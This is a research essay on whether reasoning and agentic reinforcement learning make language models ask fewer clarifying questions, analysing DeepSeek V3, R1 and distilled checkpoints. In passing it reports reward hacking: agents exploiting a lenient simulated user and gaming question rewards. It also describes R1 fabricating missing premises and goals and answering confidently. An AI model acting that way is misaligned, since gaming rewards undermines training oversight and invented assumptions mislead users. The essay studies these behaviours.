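# Comparing open-weight model checkpoints before and after agentic reinforcement learning: what the pairs reveal about clarification-seeking

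## Model checkpoints, clarifying questions and what a comparison can estimate

Developers train large language models in stages and periodically save the weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. Each saved set of weights is a checkpoint. Some developers publish several checkpoints from one family, so anyone can run the same tasks on an earlier and a later one to study the effect of the training in between. These comparisons can be used to study clarification-seeking, which means asking the user for missing information before going ahead. Agentic reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing multi-step tasks with tools such as web search or a command line, may make models less likely to ask. Outsiders can use published checkpoints to check this, though less directly than it first appears.

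*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) includes this request as an example: "My dog was prescribed 5mg/kg Prednisone, how much should I give her?" The dose depends on the dog's weight, which the user has not given. One model might reply, "How much does she weigh?" Another might reply that a 20 kg dog needs 100 mg. The request is an underspecified task because it lacks information that the model needs to do what the user wants. The first reply is a clarifying question, which seeks the missing information before the model commits to an answer or an action. The second reply assumes a weight, and a user who overlooks the "20 kg" will give an 8 kg dog two and a half times the prescribed amount.

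A model can also make an assumption without stating it. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed details from research queries and gave the incomplete queries to three deep research agents, which search the literature and write long reports. They labelled responses Ask, Assume or Unaware, using Unaware when the agent showed no sign of noticing a gap. Unaware was the most common label for every agent. Agents that did notice a gap usually stated an assumption and carried on. Under three of the four ways of removing information, reports with a stated assumption lost more quality than Unaware reports. Wen and colleagues suggest that the unnoticed gaps may have been the mild ones, where a plausible guess was good enough.

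### From base model to agent

The survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes the first stage, pretraining, as behaviour cloning. The model learns to assign high probability to a fixed collection of text, much of it from the web. The resulting base model can continue a text but has not learned to act as an assistant. After the dog question it might produce a dose, a second owner's question or the rest of a forum page, so how often it "asks" depends heavily on how the prompt frames the text.

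Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model to imitate example responses. If the examples answer every request, including vague ones, the model learns to answer vague requests. If some examples ask a question first, it learns to do that. In preference tuning, developers supply pairs of better and worse responses to the same prompt. They may fit a separate reward model to people's choices and train against its scores, or use direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns directly from the pairs. Preference tuning favours a clarifying question only if the labeller prefers it to a complete answer, and a labeller who compares two single responses never sees the conversation that would have followed the question. SFT and preference tuning together usually produce an instruct model, which follows instructions and replies directly.

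A reasoning model writes a long reasoning trace before its answer. Developers produce such models in two ways. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model attempts a problem many times, an automatic check scores each attempt, for example against a known answer, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. Reasoning distillation is SFT on traces that another model wrote. The student may resemble its teacher closely, but it has received no reward for its own attempts, so a change in its behaviour is not an effect of reinforcement learning on the student.

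Agentic reinforcement learning also trains on the model's own attempts, but each attempt is a sequence of steps. The model searches, reads files, runs code and sees the results before it decides what to do next. The reward depends on the outcome, such as whether a program passes its tests.

### Single-turn maths and many-step tasks

RLVR on maths and agentic training share algorithms, but they differ in a way that matters a good deal for clarifying questions. In Zhang and colleagues' formal scheme, a single-turn episode begins with a prompt and ends once the model has produced one response. Training maximises E[r(a)], the expected score r of the response a. This holds even for a reasoning trace of ten thousand words, because the whole trace is part of one response and the model receives nothing from outside while writing it.

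At each step t of an agentic episode, the model receives an observation and chooses an action aₜ, which may be text or a tool call and which changes the state sₜ of its environment. Training maximises E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)], the expected sum of the rewards R over all steps, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. R is positive when the model completes the task, sometimes takes a smaller positive value when it makes progress, and is otherwise 0.

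An episode of this sort is long enough to include a question and an answer. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes an open family of models, reports that over 100 steps of reinforcement learning, the tool-use model's episodes grew from 13.4 to 19.3 turns and from 10,700 to 18,300 tokens (word fragments), while its success rate rose from 47.3% to 53.0%. Long episodes finish late and so are counted under later versions of the weights, which may distort such curves somewhat.

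A maths problem from a training set normally contains everything the solver needs, and there is nobody to ask. If a model becomes less willing to ask its user questions after training on such problems, it has carried over a habit from tasks where questions were useless to tasks where they can help. Agentic training could cause the same carry-over, but it could also directly teach a model about asking questions if the environment allows them. Results for one kind of training are therefore weak evidence about the other.

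### The incentive hypothesis and its rival

One reason to expect fewer questions after agentic training is that a question brings no benefit if no user can answer it during training. Suppose an agent lacks some fact and its best guess succeeds with probability p, for a reward of 1. If it asks first, it gets no answer and has to make the same guess one step later, which lowers its expected reward from p to γp, where γ < 1 is the discount factor. An algorithm that makes better-rewarded behaviour more probable should, over enough episodes, make questions rare.

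In single-turn training the loss is larger, because the question is itself the response. The episode ends with a reward of 0 where a guess would have earned p on average. An agentic run loses just as much if its harness treats a message to the user as the end of the run. (The harness is the software around the model that supplies its prompt, tools, limits and any channel to the user.)

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue more generally, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, that training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) gives a formal version of the argument, in which the best strategy is never to abstain when a grader marks responses only as right or wrong. It lists SWE-bench, a widely used test of repairs to real software, among the benchmarks graded this way. Both arguments concern replies such as "I don't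 know", which end the exchange. They don't carry over directly to clarifying questions, which can lead to a better answer. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) considers a setting where each question carries an explicit penalty α. If a question raises expected accuracy by δ, asking beats answering directly when α is smaller than δ. When training has no user to answer questions, δ is zero. The incentive against asking therefore comes from the training environment, since reinforcement learning itself has no built-in bias against questions.

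Where a simulated user does reply, training can have the opposite effect. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), a cooperative simulated user revealed the next part of its hidden goal whenever the agent vaguely invited it to add more information. The agent learned to exploit this by repeating such invitations, and the researchers had to switch to a stricter user for training. In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) removed the reward for questions that the user could answer easily, and the agents asked more and more questions that the user could not answer, or could answer only with extra work. When Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues (2025) rewarded good clarifying questions directly in *SpeakRL*, task success rose from 25.63% to 46.17%.

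The assumption that extra steps lower the expected reward is shakier than the assumption that no user is present. In the household simulator of *ZeroHero* (2026), an episode allows 60 decisions, including at most 50 physical actions and at most eight accepted questions. Each question uses up a decision, and only completing the task counts as success, but an agent can ask all eight questions and still take all 50 physical actions, with two decisions left. *UserRL* (2025), a set of training environments with simulated users, sets its step penalties to zero by default. The longer episodes of *K2-Horizon* also weaken the assumption, since that training plainly did not teach the model to use fewer turns. If γ is 1 and the step limit is generous, a useless question does not lower the expected reward, so the argument predicts no particular pressure against asking it. The argument is strongest in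 settings where a question ends the run.

Wen and colleagues note that developers typically train deep research agents on fully specified queries. Such an agent seldom or never lacks information that only a user could supply, so any training pressure against asking discourages unnecessary questions, which is an improvement. The hypothesis also requires this reluctance to spread to tasks where a question would help. This is plausible but has to be measured.

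A model could also ask fewer questions because it has become better at inferring what its user wants. It then gains less from asking (its δ is smaller), so by the condition above it should ask less. For example, a coding agent that has learned to read the surrounding files before it edits may find a convention that the user forgot to mention. Reinforcement learning on real tasks could well produce this skill, and question counts alone would not distinguish its effect from that of the incentive hypothesis.

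The two explanations predict different results on tasks where the later model does not ask. If it asks less because it guesses better, it should succeed on more of these tasks, at comparable difficulty. If the incentive is the cause, its guesses should be no better than before. Tasks whose missing fact cannot be inferred, such as the weight of an unknown dog, are especially useful because skill cannot supply that fact. Wen and colleagues' findings on guessing are discouraging, though they compared different agents rather than one agent before and after training. When queries lacked details, the agents took more of their search terms from what they had learned in training and fewer from the query, and their reports met fewer of the user's needs. The two agents trained specifically for deep research beat GPT-5.4 with tools on complete queries, but their scores generally fell more when details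 were removed. However, higher scores have more room to fall, and the three agents differ in many ways besides their research training.

### The change in the ask rate

The ask rate is the share of tasks on which a model asks at least one clarifying question, so five questions about one booking count the same as one. Sun and colleagues use nearly the same measure, the percentage of instances with at least one question, which they call the "ask ratio". They report it separately for vague and precise versions of the prompts. Their agent reaches the user through a dedicated tool, which makes questions easy to count. In ordinary chat, somebody has to decide which questions are clarifying. "Shall I also add a chart?" is not a clarifying question if the model has already done what it was going to do.

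The comparison is meant to estimate the ask rate after agentic reinforcement learning minus the ask rate before it, with everything else held fixed, including the starting weights, all earlier training, the tasks, the harness and the wording of the prompt. Wording alone can change the ask rate considerably. For example, the prompt in *LHAW* (2026), a method for removing information from long tasks, includes a warning that details may be missing and directs the agent to a tool for asking, but leaves the decision to the agent.

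The sign of the difference does not show whether the training did harm. *Asking What Matters* (2026) examined software tasks in which an agent questions a simulated user before starting work, and found that performance often levels off or declines as the number of questions grows. Irrelevant or unusable answers clutter the agent's context, and every question takes up the user's time. A negative difference might mean that the model has stopped asking questions that lead to such answers.

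### Parents, children and siblings

Measuring the difference properly requires two checkpoints separated only by reinforcement learning. Whether a published pair qualifies depends on how its checkpoints are related. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) formally defines these relationships as a tree. The root is a pretrained model, and every other model has exactly one parent, whose weights were the starting point for its training. Models with the same parent are siblings, so developers trained the checkpoints in a sibling pair separately from the same base model, rather than training one directly from the other as in a parent-child pair.

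Suppose that a developer turns a base model into an instruct model I. Separately, the developer fine-tunes the same base model on reasoning or agent examples to get a checkpoint S, and then applies reinforcement learning to S to get R. The developer publishes I and R and keeps S. Writing A for the ask rate, the comparison open to outsiders is

A(R) − A(I) = [A(R) − A(S)] + [A(S) − A(I)].

Only A(R) − A(S) is the effect of reinforcement learning. The other bracketed term reflects differences in examples and preference data, and it can be positive or negative. If the agent examples never contained a question while the chat examples often did, R will ask fewer questions than I does, even if reinforcement learning changed nothing. Without S, nobody outside the company can separate the two terms. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, perhaps the best-known pair of open-weight chat and reasoning models,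 are siblings in this sense.

A parent-child pair removes that problem if reinforcement learning is the only training step between the two models, but often it is not. Kirichenko and colleagues compare two reasoning models with their parent instruct models, and argue that this isolates the effect of reasoning from differences in architecture and pretraining data. The comparison does hold those two things constant, but it cannot show what kind of training produced the change. A child model that learned to reason by distillation has had no reinforcement learning since the parent checkpoint.

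SFT can account for most of the change between a starting model and the version released after reinforcement learning. *Agent-R²* (2026) reports figures for a starting model, the same model after SFT, and the same model after SFT and reinforcement learning, on office work that ends in a document or other deliverable. The starting model wrote its deliverable straight after an unfixed error in 55% of cases, compared with 16% after SFT and 11% after reinforcement learning. SFT produced 39 of the 44 percentage points of that fall, but someone who had only the first and last checkpoints might well credit all of it to reinforcement learning. Skipping over an error is different from failing to ask a question, so SFT's share of any change in asking may be very different, and it can't be measured from the first and last checkpoints alone.

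The "before" checkpoint can already include agent training. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) compared successive checkpoints from before post-training (SFT and everything after it) on a 500-task SWE-bench set, with eight runs per task. After the developers added records of agents at work to the training text, the share of runs in which the model edited source files on its own initiative rose to 42.86%, and it resolved 27.30% of the tasks. The same stage also introduced training on longer texts, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two changes. A model labelled "base" may already have been trained on many transcripts of agents that proceed without asking questions.

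A model's family history is sometimes hard to establish. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) analysed more than 800,000 entries on Hugging Face, the main public repository for open models, and found that about 60% had no description or one that gave no useful information about the model's origin. The more informative descriptions often named the root of the tree but not the immediate parent. Most of those entries are not well-documented releases from large developers, but large developers also leave out intermediate checkpoints. The formal scheme in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* assumes that there are no unobserved intermediate models, but the missing S above is one. Merged models do not fit a tree because they combine the weights of several others and so have more than one parent. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study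 of two million models on Hugging Face, therefore restricts its analysis of families to fine-tuning.

Multi-turn tasks complicate the comparison of even a perfect parent-child pair in a way that single-turn tests do not. *Reach or Solve?* (2026) points out that SFT and reinforcement-learning checkpoints can receive the same task, build up different histories and end up with scores from different states. This can also affect clarifying questions. One agent may open the configuration file at step 3 and find the missing setting, while the other never opens the file and reaches step 10 with good reason to ask. Their ask rates differ, but they may be equally willing to ask in the same situation. The overall difference is still an effect of the training, but to learn whether the training changed the decision to ask, a researcher would have to put both checkpoints in the same half-finished task.

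### An invented example

Suppose someone has a clean pair of checkpoints and runs both on underspecified tasks and on complete versions of the same tasks. The figures below are invented.

| Ask rate (invented figures) | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified tasks | 40% | 25% | −15 points |
| Complete tasks | 10% | 3% | −7 points |
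| Gap between the two | 30 points | 22 points | −8 points |

A study that used only underspecified tasks would report a 15-point fall in how often the model asks clarifying questions. On complete tasks, where questions are unnecessary, asking also fell, by 7 points. The gap between the two task types, a rough measure of how well the model matches its questions to the need for them, therefore narrowed by only 8 points. Part of the 15-point fall is a general decline in asking, so reporting all of it as a loss of sensitivity to missing information would overstate that loss.

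The table can reasonably be read using ratios as well as subtraction. In proportional terms, questions on complete tasks fell by 70% and questions on underspecified tasks by 37.5%. Before training, the model was four times as likely to ask when something was missing; afterwards, it was about eight times as likely. On that reading, the model has become more selective while asking less. Both descriptions are correct, and which one matters depends on the purpose. The higher ratio doesn't help a user with an underspecified task, who now faces a 75% chance that the model goes ahead without asking, up from 60%. But anyone studying whether training damaged the model's ability to tell the two kinds of task apart needs to consider the ratio before concluding that it did.

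The number of tasks also matters. With 100 tasks in each cell and independent samples, the standard error of the 8-point change in the gap is about 7 points, so the narrowing could easily be due to chance. With 500 tasks per cell, the standard error is about 3 points.

### Abstention as a stand-in for asking

Few studies report ask rates for pairs of checkpoints. More report abstention, which is a broader category. Kirichenko and colleagues define it as a response that refrains from directly answering the question, whether by admitting a lack of knowledge, expressing uncertainty or caveats, pointing out what makes the prompt unanswerable, or asking for clarification. In the dog example, "How much does she weigh?", "I can't say" and "That depends on her weight, so please check with your vet" are all abstentions, but only the first asks for the missing number.

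A change in abstention is thus the change in clarifying questions plus the change in every other way of not answering. Abstention can fall without any change in the ask rate, for example if training replaces "I can't say" with a confident guess. The ask rate can also fall while abstention holds steady, if training replaces questions with caveats. The judge model in *AbstentionBench*, a language model, labels each response only as abstaining or not, so anyone who wanted to know which kind of response changed would have to relabel the responses rather than rely on the published scores.

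The mix of prompts adds to the problem. *AbstentionBench* has more than 35,000 unanswerable questions in six groups, and for several of the groups a clarifying question is not the obvious remedy. One group has questions with no agreed answer, which would stay unanswerable however much the user added, and another has questions whose answers may have changed since the model's training. Two groups concern underspecification, either because the context lacks a required detail or because the user's intention is unclear, and their results bear much more directly on clarification-seeking than the overall average does. Even there, *AbstentionBench* created some of the maths items by deleting all the text before the final question. These prompts look as if the user forgot to paste in the problem, and a model's reaction to such an unusual case may be weak evidence of whether it would ask which of two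 databases to delete.

An agent with tools can also look for the missing information, an option that a single-turn test leaves out. Wen and colleagues argue that research agents should distinguish uncertainty that more searching can resolve from information that only the user can supply. An agent that finds the dog's weight in a veterinary record doesn't need to ask or abstain. A test of agents therefore has to leave out a fact that only the user can supply, and count questions separately from other ways of holding back.

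## DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1

V3 and R1, two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, are an imperfect test of how reasoning training affects a model's tendency to ask questions. They share a base model, V3 replies directly while R1 reasons at length first, and anyone can download both. But DeepSeek trained each from that base, so V3 is not an earlier version of R1. DeepSeek also trained each partly on text generated by the other or a closely related model.

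### V3-Base and the V3 chat model

DeepSeek trained V3-Base on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The later report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), adds that this text came from ordinary web pages and e-books, with no deliberately added synthetic data, but that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. V3-Base was therefore trained on a fair amount of chatbot output before any assistant training, and may have learned some chatbot behavior from it, perhaps including how readily to ask questions.

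DeepSeek made the V3 chat model by fine-tuning V3-Base on 1.5 million examples and then applying reinforcement learning. It used rules to score answers that a program could check, such as maths results and code, and a learned reward model to score the rest, including creative writing. Because V3 has already been through reinforcement learning, anyone who uses it as the "before" model is comparing two different courses of reinforcement learning.

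DeepSeek used an internal R1-type model to produce the first version of V3's training examples for maths, code and logic. The model's answers were accurate but too long and badly formatted, so DeepSeek trained specialist models on a mix of its responses and ordinary ones, used them to generate new solutions, and kept the best for V3. In a trial on the older V2.5 model, such data raised the score on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, from 74.6% to 83.2% and nearly doubled the average response length. If reinforcement learning had made the R1-type model less likely to ask clarifying questions, the examples could have passed some of that effect on to V3. The difference between V3 and R1 would then understate the effect of reinforcement learning, and there could be an effect even if the two models asked equally often.

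### R1-Zero

DeepSeek also applied reinforcement learning directly to V3-Base, with no supervised examples in between, and called the result R1-Zero. The algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model write 16 attempts at each problem. Each attempt i receives a reward rᵢ, and training uses its advantage,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards).

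Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. R1-Zero's reward was the equally weighted sum of an accuracy score and a format score. The format score depended on whether the model had put its reasoning inside the designated tags.

Suppose that, of 16 attempts at a problem, eight are correct, seven are wrong and one asks a clarifying question. All are in the right format, and correctness and format are each worth 1. The correct attempts receive 2 and the others receive 1, so the mean is 1.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5. The question gets an advantage of −1, the same as a wrong answer. If none of the 16 attempts is correct, they all receive the same reward and the model learns nothing from that problem. The training signal against asking therefore comes from problems that the model can already solve some of the time.

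Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. R1-Zero differs from its parent, V3-Base, only by reinforcement learning, so comparing these two isolates the effect of that training much better than comparing V3 with R1. But the pair is a poor test of assistant behaviour. V3-Base is not an assistant, and DeepSeek's template describes a conversation in which the user asks a question "and the Assistant solves it", so a model continuing this text is unlikely to ask anything. R1-Zero is a weak assistant too. It sometimes mixes Chinese and English in one response, and after its reasoning it tends to give only the final answer. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions about the form of its response, it scored 46.6%, against 86.1% for V3. If both V3-Base and R1-Zero almost never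 asked for clarification, we would learn little about how the same training affects a model that does.

### The stages of R1

R1 came from four further training stages, two supervised and two of reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* reports benchmark scores for the intermediate checkpoints, Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3. In the table below, the AlpacaEval 2.0 score is how often a judge model prefers the checkpoint's response to a reference model's.

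| Checkpoint | Training stage that produced it | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2.0 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on V3-Base | 46.6 | 24.7 | 77.9 |
| Dev1 | SFT on thousands of reasoning examples | 71.7 | 50.1 | 59.0 |
| Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems | 72.0 | 55.8 | 74.0 |
| Dev3 | SFT on about 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 62.1 | 78.1 |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems and general requests | 83.3 | 87.6 | 79.8 |

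For the first stage, R1-Zero generated solutions, DeepSeek kept the correct and readable ones, and people and language models rewrote them in a conversational, first-person style. The reinforcement learning that followed was similar to R1-Zero's but added a reward for keeping the reasoning in one language. Across its reinforcement learning, DeepSeek used about 26,000 maths problems, 17,000 coding problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems.

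Dev2 then wrote solutions to a larger set of problems. DeepSeek again kept only the correct ones, about 600,000 of them, and added about 200,000 examples on other subjects, some of which it took from V3's own training data. This second supervised stage carries much the same pressure as reinforcement learning, since a response that asked a question instead of solving the problem would not have survived the filter. The examples are also almost all single exchanges, with an average of 1.0 rounds per conversation. R1 therefore saw very few cases in which an assistant asks something, the user replies and the assistant gives a better answer, and *DeepSeek-R1* concedes that the model's multi-turn ability may suffer. (FlagEval's multi-turn tests, which come up with the Qwen3 models, bear on that ability.)

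Two other details of the recipe could have opposite effects on how often R1 asks clarifying questions. For some of the general examples, DeepSeek wanted reasoning traces that begin by working out the user's situation and needs, including unstated ones, and human annotators checked the results. A model that imitates such traces learns to infer what is missing, which gives it less reason to ask. The last stage contains a reward that may favour asking. To train the reward model for helpfulness, DeepSeek had V3 compare pairs of responses and kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. DeepSeek told V3 that when a prompt is ambiguous, it is "more helpful and appropriate to ask for clarifications" than to answer on assumptions. The effect of this instruction depends on how many of the pairs compared a clarifying question with an answer. DeepSeek also used the preference reward only in the last 400 of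 the stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training with it risked teaching R1 to exploit the reward model. V3 may have had a similar incentive, since DeepSeek built R1's reward models on V3's pipeline.

The recipe contains two pairs suited to this comparison, since only reinforcement learning separates Dev1 from Dev2 and Dev3 from R1. DeepSeek published scores for the three Dev checkpoints but not their weights, so outsiders cannot measure their ask rates. The scores do show that the two rounds of reinforcement learning had different effects. The first raised the AIME score by 15 points and barely changed IFEval, while the second added less than 2 points on AIME and more than 25 on AlpacaEval 2.0. If training affects asking as it affects other conversational habits, the second round, whose reward may have favoured questions, probably changed it more.

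V3 and R1 also differ in ways that have little to do with solving problems. R1 scores much higher on AlpacaEval 2.0 (87.6 against 70.0) and recalls more facts on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions (30.1% against 24.9%), but it follows explicit instructions slightly less well (83.3% against 86.1% on IFEval). These figures come from two reports whose settings may not match exactly, but models that differ this much could have different ask rates for many reasons besides rewards for correct answers.

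### Maths problems with something missing

*Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed test of whether R1 asks for missing information. Its dataset, CRITIC-math, takes complete problems from MATH 500 and the easier part of Omni-MATH and removes either a premise or the goal. One problem with a missing premise reads, "A bicycle is traveling. What is the bicycle's speed expressed in inches per second?" The version with a missing goal gives the bicycle's speed but has no question. The test set has 1,311 incomplete problems, plus complete ones for comparison.

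Huang and colleagues tested R1 with the problem alone and with an added instruction to ask a clarification question if it needed information. They counted only the responses that asked for information, so these ask rates exclude responses that abstained without asking.

| R1's ask rate | Problem alone | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| MATH 500, premise missing | 21.1% | 48.7% |
| MATH 500, goal missing | 4.3% | 48.7% |
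| MATH 500, complete | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| Omni-MATH, premise missing | 18.7% | 44.0% |
| Omni-MATH, goal missing | 3.2% | 53.5% |
| Omni-MATH, complete | 3.4% | 3.8% |

Given only the problem, R1 asked for clarification in about a fifth of the cases with a missing premise. When an Omni-MATH problem had no goal, R1 asked no more often than when the problem was complete. The entire text of one such problem was a requirement to solve it without a calculator. R1 invented a triangle, gave it coordinates and calculated its area. The instruction made R1 ask much more often, so much of the low ask rate seems to reflect default behaviour rather than inability. Even with the instruction, R1 asked nothing about roughly half of the incomplete problems.

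In some of its failures, R1 seems to choose not to ask. Huang and colleagues told R1 that a living room was 6 metres long and asked how many 60-centimetre tiles it needed. R1 replied that the width was missing and the problem was ambiguous, but still gave the answer as 10. When a premise was missing and R1 did not ask, its reasoning had recognised the need for clarification in 21% of cases with the instruction and 24% without it. In about three quarters of cases, the reasoning tried to fill the gap, for instance by assuming a value. Huang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models notice missing information but prefer to solve the problem anyway. This explains the missing-premise results reasonably well, and the true rate of noticing may be higher, because they examined only the first ten steps of long traces. But it is a poor explanation of the failures where the goal was missing, since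 R1 recognised the need to ask in only 1% to 4% of them and made up a goal in about 95% or more.

Besides being the subject of this study, R1 rewrote the problems, confirmed that they were incomplete and, where there was no instruction, judged whether a response contained a question. Human evaluators who checked a tenth of the problems agreed with R1 in about 95% of cases, which is reassuring about the problems but isn't evidence about its judgements of responses. With the instruction, a text search for the word "clarification" replaced R1 as the judge, so those figures don't depend on its judgements. They may depend on how much randomness the researchers allow in the model's output. On a small sample of MATH 500 problems with missing premises, R1 asked for clarification in 56% of cases with no randomness and 38% with a moderate amount, although the differences were much smaller in the other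 three samples.

The main limitation for this comparison is that Huang and colleagues tested five reasoning models, including R1, but not V3. When given only the problem, R1 asked for clarification least often of the five on both kinds of incomplete problem, but without results for V3 we cannot tell whether R1's training lowered the rate. The separate missing-premise scores for R1 that appear with the Qwen2.5-32B and Llama 3.3 70B models measure abstention, not clarification-seeking.

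In a second experiment from the same study, Huang and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning without any reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base, a small base model from Alibaba, on R1's responses to other problems, keeping only those where R1 had solved a complete problem or asked about an incomplete one. One version learned from the final responses only and another from the reasoning traces as well. When instructed to ask if necessary, the first version asked on 78.4% of MATH 500 problems with a missing premise and the second on 57.4%. On complete problems, the rates were 4.1% and 1.2%. The two versions share a base model and a source of examples, so the reasoning traces probably caused most of the 21-point gap. One possible reason is that a trace is far longer than the question at the end of it, so the question is only a small part of what the model learns to imitate.

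The mix of training problems had an even larger effect. A version trained only on final responses to complete problems asked for clarification in 0.5% of cases, while one trained only on incomplete problems asked every time, even when nothing was missing. DeepSeek used different supervised examples for V3 and R1, and this experiment suggests that such a difference could outweigh any effect of reinforcement learning on how often the models ask.

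### V3 and R1 on the same queries

In *CLAIM*, Yang, Zhao and Dou (2026) ran V3 and R1 under the same conditions. Their main purpose was to train their own model to decide when to ask a clarifying question, and they used V3 and R1, without further training, as baselines. In each test, the model received a single query and either answered it or asked a clarifying question. The three test sets were ClariLM-test, with about 2,000 synthetic queries; IN3, with 108 task instructions, most of them vague; and CLAMBER, with about 3,200 queries on general subjects.

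Yang and colleagues report how often each model made the right choice (accuracy) and its F1 score, which combines the share of necessary questions the model asked with the share of its questions that were necessary. They do not report ask rates for V3 and R1, but these follow from the two scores. If π is the share of queries that need clarification and q is the share on which the model asks, then

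q = (1 − accuracy) / (1 − F1) − π.

The table shows separate ask rates, calculated from the same scores, for queries that need clarification and for complete queries.

| Test set | Model | All queries | Queries needing clarification | Complete queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClariLM-test | V3 | 50% | 73% | 14% |
| ClariLM-test | R1 | 72% | 71% | 74% |
| IN3 | V3 | 66% | 74% | 8% |
| IN3 | R1 | 80% | 80% | 79% |
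| CLAMBER | V3 | 41% | 50% | 32% |
| CLAMBER | R1 | 63% | 71% | 55% |

R1 asked more often than V3 on all three test sets, the opposite of what we would expect if reasoning training made models reluctant to ask. But on two of the sets, R1 asked about equally often whether or not anything was missing, while V3 was far more selective. On ClariLM-test, a model that asked about every query would have been right 61.9% of the time, and R1 managed 53.8%. On CLAMBER, R1 asked more often about both complete and incomplete queries, but the gap between the two was similar for both models (16 points for R1 and 18 for V3). A study that looked only at incomplete queries would have found R1 slightly behind V3 on the first set and ahead on the other two, and would have missed R1's main weakness, its poor selectivity.

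The derived figures are approximate. IN3 has only 13 complete queries, so 8% is about one query and 79% is about ten. R1's accuracy on IN3, 73.08%, doesn't correspond to a whole number of correct choices out of 108, so a few of its responses were probably not scored. When R1 did ask, its questions matched the labelled missing detail more often than V3's on every set, for example 61.3% against 52.8% on CLAMBER.

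Asking for clarification on 74% of complete queries is hard to reconcile with asking on 3% or fewer of complete maths problems when the model sees only the problem. The subject matter explains part of the difference, since a maths problem has a definite answer and a request for gift ideas can nearly always be narrowed down. The prompt may explain more. Yang and colleagues published their prompts with their code, not in the paper, and a prompt that offers the model a choice between answering and asking could easily raise the ask rate, as the instruction in CRITIC-math did. *DeepSeek-R1* also warns that the model is sensitive to prompts. So the comparison shows that V3 and R1 behave differently under one protocol, but the higher ask rate may not carry over to ordinary use.

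The difference also can't be attributed to reinforcement learning, because V3 and R1 were trained separately from the same base model. The reward that favoured clarification may not explain R1's extra questions, since V3 may have had the same incentive. A long reasoning trace also gives a model more opportunity to find something unclear in a clear request.

The model that Yang and colleagues trained themselves offers a better-controlled comparison, because only reinforcement learning separates its two checkpoints. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 10,000 synthetic examples and then applied GRPO, the algorithm that DeepSeek used, with a reward for choosing correctly between answering and asking. By the same calculation, GRPO raised the ask rate by about 2 points on ClariLM-test and IN3 and by about 8 on CLAMBER, and the accuracy of the model's choices rose by 2 to 3 points on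 each. R1-Zero's reward gave a question no more than a wrong answer, so GRPO with that reward would lead the model to ask less often on problems it can sometimes solve.

### Agentic training in the DeepSeek family

All of these results concern single exchanges. Neither V3 nor R1 can serve as the "after" model in a test of agentic reinforcement learning, because the training that DeepSeek describes for them does not include it. *DeepSeek-R1* states that R1 cannot use tools such as search engines or calculators, which DeepSeek expects to fix in the next version. R1's training did include about 8,000 bug-fixing problems from real software projects, but each came with a description of the fault, the faulty code and a set of tests. DeepSeek did not use large-scale reinforcement learning on software engineering because evaluating each attempt took too long, and it says this is why R1 improved so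 little on V3 in that area.

Good scores on software benchmarks do not show that a model has had agentic training. V3 resolved 42.0% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and R1 resolved 49.2%. DeepSeek obtained V3's figure with Agentless, a repair procedure in which the model completes fixed steps instead of choosing its own.

DeepSeek could therefore have added agentic training only after the original R1, and the V3 and R1 reports cannot show whether R1-0528, V3.1, V3.2 or V4 offers a usable pair. Comparing any of these with the original R1 would also capture whatever else DeepSeek changed between releases. If DeepSeek mixed agent tasks with maths problems and preference rewards in the agentic stage, as it mixed reasoning problems with general requests in the last stage of R1, even checkpoints from immediately before and after that stage would show only a combined effect.

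## Reasoning models derived from Qwen2.5-32B and Llama 3.3 70B

DeepSeek and outside researchers soon used R1's reasoning traces to fine-tune open models from Alibaba and Meta, which produced pairs where the reasoning model is derived directly from a public instruct model. These pairs are more closely matched than V3 and R1. In two sets of tests, the reasoning models generally abstained much less often than the instruct models. But most of the reasoning models learned by imitation, so the tests are weak evidence about the effect of reinforcement learning.

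### How the models are related

The numbers in the models' names give their size in billions of weights.

| Model | Starting checkpoint | Later training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-32B base model | Alibaba's assistant training |
| s1.1-32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT on 1,000 examples with R1's traces |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Probably the Qwen2.5-32B base model | SFT on about 800,000 examples |
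| QwQ-32B | Probably the Qwen2.5-32B base model | Reinforcement learning, probably after some SFT |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | A Llama base model | Meta's assistant training |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | SFT on R1's output |

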